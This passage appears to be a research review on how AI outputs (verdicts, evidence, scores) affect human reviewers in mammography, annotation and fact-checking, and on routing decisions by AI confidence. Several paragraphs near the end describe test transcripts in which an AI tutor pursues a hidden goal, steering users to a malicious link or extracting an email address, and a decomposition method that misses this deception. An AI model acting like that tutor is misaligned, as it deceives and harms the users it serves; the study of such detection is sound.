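On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. Readers also fixed their gaze less often, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less and paused less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the mammograms.

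A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers using the AI missed almost half the cancers they had found alone. Some readers probably looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. That would fit the higher threshold for recall that Alberdi and colleagues describe, which is harder to prevent than a hasty search.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when readers saw the marks. This means they made fewer false alarms, whereas following the marks would have led them to make more.

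A case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged the mammogram without AI, but only two did with the marks visible. The researchers counted any mark on a healthy breast as a false alarm, but a radiologist already worried about an area could reasonably find a score of 35 reassuring.

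The readers may also have become generally more reluctant to recall women in the second session, which alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The design can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided session first, although the unchanged gaze on correctly handled cases is some evidence against it.

These percentages don't carry over to ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, whereas under 1% of the women in the Swedish trial had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed. If an AI misses a tenth of cancers in practice, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cases lowers overall sensitivity by about 3 points. A gain of 4 points on the other nine-tenths would more than make up for it. The study also used only one company's software, and its readers had little experience with AI. No group recorded a judgement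 before seeing the marks, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first would have helped readers catch the cancers they missed.

Accuracy has fallen further when the advice was more explicit. Sánchez gives figures from an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested diagnostic category for each mammogram. When the category was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The "AI" was fake, and the experimenters made its first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' confidence.

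AI marks can also help by directing reviewers' attention, when they are in the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately.

Reviewers may find a machine's wrong opinion easier to resist than a person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first reading came from an AI rather than a person. Accuracy was still higher overall when a person read first, at 85.0% compared with 80.8%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

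### When labels need to be independent

Sometimes the reviewers' judgements serve as the answer key for testing the AI. If the AI has already influenced those judgements, the test is partly circular.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 paid annotators to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

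When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. With plain-text suggestions, the number of excerpts labeled "Basing decisions on data" also rose from 4 to 19, turning the rarest personal reason for vaccination into one of the most common. A health department might have planned a different campaign if it had relied on these labels instead of the unaided ones.

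These annotators don't seem to have been careless, and a supervisor watching them work would have had little reason to worry. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. They took longer with AI help, partly because they had to answer an extra question about each set of suggestions. They also felt more confident with the help.

To see how this inflates a model's score, consider F1, a common measure of agreement between a model's labels and an answer key. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a single label it is

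F1 = 2 × items that both labelled / (items the model labelled + items the people labelled)

Suppose that people working alone apply a label to 20 excerpts and a model applies it to 30, with 12 in common. The model's F1 is 24/50, or 0.48. Now suppose the people see the model's choices first. They add 10 of the 18 excerpts that only the model would have labelled and drop 4 of the 8 that only they would have. They now label 26 excerpts, 22 of them in common with the model, and F1 rises to 44/56, or 0.79, even though the model's labels are the same.

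The real scores rose by about as much. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama is an open model from Meta, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was graded on labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

The suggestions may have helped people notice some themes they had overlooked, since the task is subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed, and their majority view is not a perfect standard. But the score would rise whether annotators had learned something or merely copied, so we can't tell from the score which happened. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose also rose, from 8% to as much as 38%, but this agreement isn't reassuring because all five had seen the same suggestions.

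Assisting the annotators with one model and testing another would not fully solve the problem. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unaided people, so labels influenced by one would probably favour the other.

The case for judging first is much stronger for answer keys than for everyday decisions, because even helpful advice makes scores measured against the key hard to interpret. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, cite this risk in explaining how they labelled short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo. Their annotators judged independently, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed. This still biases the key slightly towards the model, because when labels are yes-or-no, correcting one the model disagreed with always makes it match the model's. Gao and colleagues partly guarded against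 this by also auditing random cases and by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

### Patients' trust in the doctor

People affected by a decision may also care whether the reviewer judged before seeing the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in Germany in which people imagined being patients at four eye consultations. In the first, 489 participants trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features in the images. Several volunteered that they would prefer the doctor to form a view before seeing the AI's.

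The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that preference. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.17 when the doctor used no AI, 4.87 when the doctor looked at an AI diagnosis alongside the images, and 5.35 when the doctor made an assessment first. Timing made almost no difference when the AI only highlighted features (5.51 and 5.54), which suggests people were worried about the doctor adopting a ready-made diagnosis.

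Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less, and did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI diagnosis at once (5.38) and those who judged first (5.67). Most participants were students in their twenties, many of whom also worked, and the consultations were imaginary. The doctors who judged first also told the patient their own assessment before consulting the AI, so some of the extra trust may have come from hearing it. A hospital that changed the order without telling patients might therefore gain no trust. Patients' approval also doesn't show that judging first would improve diagnoses.

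### The first answer as an anchor

Once people have committed to an answer, they may defend it against good advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, compares two sets of experiments on this problem. Students looked at about 200 photographs of military terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computerised detector also gave an answer.

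When students saw the detector's verdict first, they made errors on 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as more over-reliance than under-reliance. In the other experiments, students saw the verdict only after recording their own answer and their confidence in it. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen photographs. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own.

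Those students turned down money to stand by their answers, much as Almog's annotators kept theirs in over a third of disagreements with a more accurate AI. About a quarter of the students in one of the experiments said they trusted themselves more than the detector. But Almog's experiments recorded errors photograph by photograph, while the students made a single choice at the end, and a student who prefers to bet on herself overall might still accept a correction on a particular photograph. Measuring how many corrections people reject because they answered first requires giving people the same cases in both orders.

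## The case for showing evidence without the verdict

Judge-first display only delays when the reviewer sees the AI's conclusion. Designers can also omit the conclusion and show only the evidence the AI found. A fact-checker would then see passages from web pages without an "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" label or a confidence figure. Supporters argue that reviewers benefit most from material they can check, and that the greatest harm comes from giving them conclusions they can copy.

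A reviewer can quickly copy a verdict, right or wrong, but if she sees only the evidence, she has to work out what it implies about the claim. The evidence may also be sound when the verdict is wrong. Suppose an AI checks the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. It finds one page that gives that date and another that says construction began in 1923, confuses the two dates, and rates the claim inaccurate. The verdict alone would mislead a reviewer, but anyone who read both passages could see that the claim is accurate. A reviewer shown only the evidence also doesn't give a provisional answer, so she has none to defend.

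### Passages compared with explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people recruited online 20 claims each to mark as true or false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and checking each claim required at least two separate sentences from the encyclopedia. One group had no help. A second saw ten paragraphs that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT with its verdict of true or false. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for each side. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

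| | No help | Passages | Explanation with verdict | Passages and explanation | Arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| Correct, when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

Passages and explanations were about equally useful on average. Readers of passages got 73% of all claims right and readers of explanations 74%, compared with 59% for people with no help. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, however, readers of its explanations did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance.

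The people who saw both had everything the passage readers had, plus a verdict and an argument for it. They took slightly longer than the passage readers, so they evidently did not skip the reading, but they got only 43% of these claims right, compared with 54% for the passage readers. This suggests that the verdict and its explanation lowered accuracy, and that showing the evidence too did not make up for this. Each group had only 16 people, who each saw four or five such claims, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

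Showing people arguments for both sides brought their accuracy back up to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. But when ChatGPT was right, people now had to pick the better of two fluent arguments, and their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Overall, people were at least as accurate when they saw only the passages.

Choosing passages over an explanation therefore costs about 8 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains about 19 when it is wrong. If p is again the probability that the AI is right, the explanation is the better display when

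8 × p > 19 × (1 − p), or p > 19/27 ≈ 0.70

ChatGPT's 78% was a little above that level, which fits the near-tie in average accuracy.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of the AI output helped. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as the correct answer. The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. Its verdict on each of these sentences was either "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", so its confidence (the share of its runs that agreed with the verdict) had to be between 50% and 100%.

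In the first wave, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, but on the 280 sentences where its own runs disagreed most (a confidence of 62% or less), it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using people's votes on those 280 and the AI's ratings on the other 1,638 gave overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so a new set would probably show a slightly smaller gain.

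The second wave tested what to show people when they take over the sentences that are hard for the AI. Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected from them (the evidence-only display). Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate, with one complete output supporting "Accurate" and another supporting "Inaccurate". Every panel included a warning that its contents could be misleading.

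The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the ten groups.

| Display | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

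The "about 45%" is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. (The 71.3% in the first row matches the majority vote from the first wave only by coincidence.)

Quotations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict nearly doubled the benefit, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points on the sentences the AI had misjudged. A verdict shown alone had no clear harmful effect. The clear losses came when a verdict appeared with reasoning or a confidence figure, so a verdict may be most harmful when it looks well supported.

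Evidence was the only display that raised average accuracy by a statistically significant amount. But the researchers compared nine displays with no help, and a difference that large would appear by chance in about one such set of comparisons in five. Evidence was also not reliably better on average than the display that added reasoning and a verdict. It is much better established that this fuller display lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, since a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

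Compared with the fuller display, evidence alone lowered accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 19 when it was wrong, so the fuller display would be better wherever the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. The corresponding threshold in the Wikipedia experiment was 70%, with a different model and different claims. The similarity may be partly luck, and people may behave differently on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

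To test how much evidence could improve the combined system, the researchers opened the evidence-only display to everyone in their pool, and 264 people took part. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's ratings on the remaining sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and the combined system reached 89.3% when people had no help, which is about 37 fewer correct sentences than with evidence.

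### Practised raters

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the unaided raters, who had voted in the first wave, whereas many of the people who saw the evidence could have already spent hours on the task. A third wave corrected for this by running a new unaided group at the same time as groups that saw one of three displays: evidence alone; evidence, reasoning and verdict; or all of these plus the confidence figure. The four groups averaged 471 people and came from a pool that by then had more fact-checking experience.

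Without help, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones. Showing people the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. Combining people's votes with the AI's ratings gave an accuracy of 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. Much of the two-point gain in the earlier round therefore probably came from practice.

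Paying for accuracy also narrowed the gap. In a side experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Among these raters, the evidence group scored 72.4% and the unaided group 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On sentences the AI had got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still made mistakes by following them.

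These results support withholding the AI's conclusions more strongly than they support showing its evidence. Conclusions misled people whether they were new to the task, practised or paid extra for correct answers. The benefit of evidence was clear only among people with less practice and no bonus, perhaps because more skilled or motivated raters do the AI's searches themselves.

### Asking for the evidence on each possibility

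Tim Miller proposed a more general version of the approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). In what he calls evaluative AI, the reviewer picks a possible answer and asks the system for the evidence for and against it. The system can rule out unlikely answers or suggest others to consider, but it doesn't have to recommend one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask which features of an X-ray support that diagnosis and which count against it, then ask the same about heart failure.

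*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two early experiments in which showing evidence without a verdict led to more accurate decisions and less over-reliance than a standard recommendation with an explanation, but slightly more under-reliance. People took no longer to decide, according to the summary in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024).

In a later study, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found no gain in accuracy from showing people evidence without a recommendation. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, including decoys, and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. The AI's prepared answers were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools for exploring the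 evidence but saw no recommendation. All five groups were about equally accurate. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9.

The groups differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. It starts with the hit rate (how often someone says yes when the theme is there) and the false-alarm rate (how often she says yes when it is not):

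sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose one reviewer has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has rates of 84% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.5, and if half the sets contain the theme, both are right 76.5% of the time. But the first has a threshold of 0.25 and the second has a threshold of −0.25, so the first misses more themes and the second reports more that are not there.

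People working without AI had an average threshold of 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from decoys, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a bias that accuracy figures don't show, and that expertise does not protect against it.

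"Bias" may be too strong a word for the shift. A threshold of 1.16 is very cautious, and people who set it that high miss many themes that are there. The recommendations moved the threshold towards zero, the neutral point. A lower threshold should worry a police analyst deciding whether evidence identifies a suspect, because it leads to more false accusations, but a doctor looking for early cancers might welcome it. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is small given a standard error of 0.06 on each estimate, so the experiment gives only weak grounds for preferring evidence to a plain recommendation, though the effect of adding an explanation is clearer.

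### Two answers instead of one

Showing reviewers several possible conclusions might give them the benefits of evidence, since they would have to choose between the conclusions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. For questions on which the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

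On the 122 questions in the final comparison, seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On some of the hardest questions, they seemed to settle on the first answer and discount the second even when the second was correct, so the display may have worked much like a single verdict.

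Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. By Jain and colleagues' standard, which compares assisted people with unassisted ones, the two answers clearly improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not clearly change it when the AI was wrong, much like the pattern for evidence. But people working alone already got four-fifths of the second group of questions wrong, so their accuracy could not fall much further. No group saw evidence without answers, so it is unclear whether quotations would have helped them more.

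The experiment also gives a reason to show conclusions in some kinds of work. On questions about long stories, people often missed a key detail on a first reading but could find it once they had seen a suggested answer and knew what to look for. Seeing a proposed answer can be the quickest way to find the evidence in a long document, but a reviewer who receives a single sentence and three quotations does not need that help.

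### Comments that a reviewer can delete

Critiques of computer code fall between evidence and verdicts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes part of the code and comments on what is wrong there. Each comment is a narrow conclusion that the reviewer can check against the quoted code. To train the model, contractors inserted subtle errors into ChatGPT's code, described each error, and rated critiques partly on whether they caught it.

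The researchers then asked contractors to write their own reviews. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Some started with a blank form, and others with a form containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, reword or add to. This second group often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but added new ones less often.

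Contractors wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's help than they did alone, but these reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented errors and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than the reviews people wrote without it. The contractors mainly removed bad comments and did little to find errors the model had missed. The pre-filled form may have encouraged this, because it gave them a list to check before they had searched the code themselves.

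OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without critiques rated only 6% of supposedly flawless answers that poorly. Part of the difference may arise because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a reviewer's agreement does not prove that the problem was real. Still, reviewers did not find a serious problem in about three-quarters of the flagged answers, so they were not simply deferring to the critic.

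### When the selection misleads

The AI still influences reviewers when its verdict is hidden, because it selects what they read. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the quotations on the screen came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict, and the required format made the AI cite every quotation in its reasoning. So even when the panel hid the verdict, the AI had chosen the quotations for a case it had already decided. Raters could probably often guess the verdict from the quotations.

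The display also seems to have been useful because the AI selected the evidence. People who saw raw search results did hardly better than people with no help, but they improved when the AI picked out the relevant lines. If the gain depends on good selection, poor selection can presumably cause harm, although the experiment found none on average. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. A system that paraphrased its sources would lack that protection.

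Missing evidence is harder for a reviewer to notice than bad evidence. Si and colleagues showed readers ten passages per claim, which contained all the evidence needed to check 81.5% of the claims. When some of the evidence was missing, the readers' accuracy fell sharply. Readers of passages were also more confident than readers of explanations, including when they were wrong. They may have assumed that the real sources they had read were sufficient.

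Reviewers have to judge the quality of evidence even when it is complete. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, with two supporting documents that they could open on the same screen. The researchers removed the names of the sources, which participants complained about. Some tried to judge the documents' reliability by their format, their language and, above all, their use of statistics. One participant described siding with the AI when the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed where the numbers came from. People who judge evidence this way could be misled by a statistic as easily as people who trust the AI can be misled by its verdict.

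An AI can also direct people to the wrong question. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5-mini broke each problem into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high and passed the rest to people. One transcript showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, but none about the tutor's behaviour. The method failed on every deception transcript in the low-confidence comparison. GPT-5-mini put together the final answers, so human judgement alone doesn't explain these failures. But a reviewer who sees only selected extracts faces the same risk, and may never learn what was left out.

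### The time it takes to read

Evidence helps only people who read it, and reading is slow. In the Wikipedia experiment, people took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. Over 1,000 claims, using passages adds about 25 hours of work, with practically the same average accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that all their displays slowed raters down compared with no help, and that evidence was among the slower ones. A team with a fixed budget might do better with quick displays and a second person checking some of the results.

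Under less favourable conditions, people may skip the evidence. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed the links that an AI supplied. In their own study, where the documents were one click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both for every claim, and only three never opened any. Convenience probably explains part of the difference. The participants also had just eight claims to assess and up to five minutes for each, which is more time than many working reviewers get.

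Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time when the panel gave only a verdict and a certainty figure, but between 55% and 57% of the time when it also gave a written explanation. The explanations did not measurably increase over-reliance, however. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, with little difference between the groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which summarises the same experiment, adds that people often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

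This result is more hopeful for combined displays than Si and colleagues' was, and the two are hard to reconcile. The tasks differed. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, which encourages people to doubt the prediction. They switched to this question after early participants, when asked only whether a claim was true, tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. Everyone in the final experiment had access to the evidence and saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with only one of them.

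### Where people still beat the AI

In the DeepMind experiments, showing evidence alone had its advantage on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, where unaided people were more accurate than the AI. On the sentences where the AI was more confident, it was right so often that people did worse than the AI whichever display they saw. Reviewers whose unaided judgement is worse than the AI's have less reason to avoid copying it, at least if accuracy is the only aim.

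People may outperform AI in only a narrow range of cases on other tasks too. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, which covered 952 questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of unaided people scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone that the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. Experts might have corrected the model more often, since the participants were not specialists and some of the questions were difficult even for people with doctorates.

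People compared best with the model on one set of deception transcripts, in which an AI tutor might be working towards a hidden goal. Their majority vote was right on 83.3% of these, compared with 81.7% for the model, and the people and the model rarely made mistakes on the same transcripts. People noticed when the tutor was steering the conversation to get someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. On material like this, a reviewer who copies the model's verdict misses cases that she would have caught herself. Showing her extracts selected by the model might protect her judgement, but only if they include the passages whose importance the model missed.

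## The case for showing the output only on some cases

Showing the AI output can help a reviewer on one item and mislead her on the next. An organisation that could tell those items apart beforehand could show the output only where it helps. One obvious way to sort them is by the AI's own score, which is available before anyone looks at the item.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a method for showing AI output on only some cases when reviewers make yes-or-no judgements, and tested it on fact-checking. They revised the paper in August 2026 to cover a newer AI model.

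### Human accuracy at each score

The method relies on a curve called V(x), where x is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees that probability classifies the statement correctly, whether they copy the AI, ignore it or spend five minutes searching the web.

If the AI's scores are calibrated, they show how accurate it is without a human reviewer. It is right 81% of the time when it calls statements scored 0.81 true, and 76% of the time when it calls statements scored 0.24 false. In general, its accuracy on statements scored x is max(x, 1 − x).

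To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 Americans online in July 2024. Each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. Participants saw each statement with a link to a Google search and a score from GPT-4o without web access, then a leading OpenAI model. They used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

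| Score shown (x) | Person who sees the score, V(x) | AI alone, max(x, 1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

Participants were right on 73.5% of all statements and the AI on 73.3%, but the differences were large when statements were grouped by the AI's score. Participants did better than the AI when its score was between about 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was more confident. They could have matched the AI by copying it, so they must have given its confident scores too little weight.

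### When hiding a score can help

Comparing V(x) with the AI's accuracy shows who should decide each case. The shape of the curve shows whether the people who decide should see the exact score.

Suppose half the statements in a batch score 0.24 and half score 0.81. If people see the scores, they get 73% of the first half and 79% of the second half right, an average of 76%. The organisation could instead tell people only the batch's average score, 0.525. People who see scores close to that are right about 63% of the time, so hiding the exact scores lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

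A curve is convex if it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For any two scores a and b,

½V(a) + ½V(b) ≥ V(½a + ½b)

The left side is accuracy when people see each case's score, and the right side is accuracy when they know only the average score. If V is convex, pooling scores cannot raise accuracy, so people should see the exact score on every case they decide.

The opposite can happen if a confident score makes people stop checking. In an invented example, people who see 0.1 or 0.9 copy the AI and are right 90% of the time, while people who see 0.5 look up every claim and are right 95% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of the 0.1 and 0.9 statements and showing 0.5 for all of them would then raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, despite removing information. Agarwal and colleagues cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, in which less precise AI advice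 led to better decisions because people put in more effort.

The fact-checkers also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 1 than on one scored 0.5. But the drop in effort did not cancel out the benefit of the extra information, and the estimated curve was close to convex throughout.

### Five policies tested

To predict the results of untested policies from this one curve, Agarwal and colleagues had to assume that only the average probability matters. Under this assumption, people should be equally accurate on statements that all score 0.7 and on an unsorted mixture of 0.5s and 0.9s, as long as the screen shows 0.7 each time. People might not behave this way, so the researchers ran a second experiment.

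In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and participants saw only the rest. To get the overall accuracy of those two policies, the researchers combined participants' accuracy with the AI's expected accuracy on the cases it decided. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

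| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three average scores | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
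| People decide everything without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without scores, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about also tend to be easier for people, which their assumption does not account for.

These results support routing much more than hiding scores. If people had to decide everything, seeing the score raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. If the AI could decide the confident cases, hiding its score on the rest changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, so a score of 0.45 or 0.6 is little help to people. Hiding those scores saved about four seconds per statement, or a little over an hour per thousand, and kept people's judgements independent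 of the AI.

Jain and colleagues showed quotations, which helped less practised people with sentences the AI was unsure about, possibly because the AI had still found a useful passage. Agarwal and colleagues showed only a number.

Combining the two sources in a more complex way would also have added little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a statistical model using both the AI's score and the probability each participant reported after seeing it would be 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.9% for simple routing.

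### Too much faith in their own searches

People can underuse an AI because they underestimate it or overestimate themselves. Both errors can produce the same V(x), so Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities participants reported with those a perfect reasoner would have given.

Participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own information. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting participants' neglect of the AI and 2.2 points for perfect reasoning.

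These estimates depend on a model of how people combine evidence, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. If the estimates are right, telling reviewers like these how good the AI is will help them little. Showing them how often they are wrong when they answer "definitely" might help more, but the experiment did not test this.

### The effect of a better model

V(x) describes how people respond to a score, so in principle it applies to scores from any calibrated AI. Agarwal and colleagues used it to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They gave Sol web access, collected its scores on 5,000 of the statements and recalculated the results without recruiting new participants.

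| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases; people see its score on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people make every decision was slightly better than using the AI alone with GPT-4o, but with Sol it would be more than three points worse, because people would reject too many of its correct answers. Under the best policy, people would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would add only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. Most of these statements would be near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, so people would beat it only narrowly.

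The estimate assumes that people would respond to a score from Sol as participants in 2024 responded to one from GPT-4o. Reviewers might trust a newer model more, or have better tools for checking claims. Some of Sol's apparent mistakes are actually errors in the answer key. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous on 12. If that small sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and reviewers have even fewer errors to catch.

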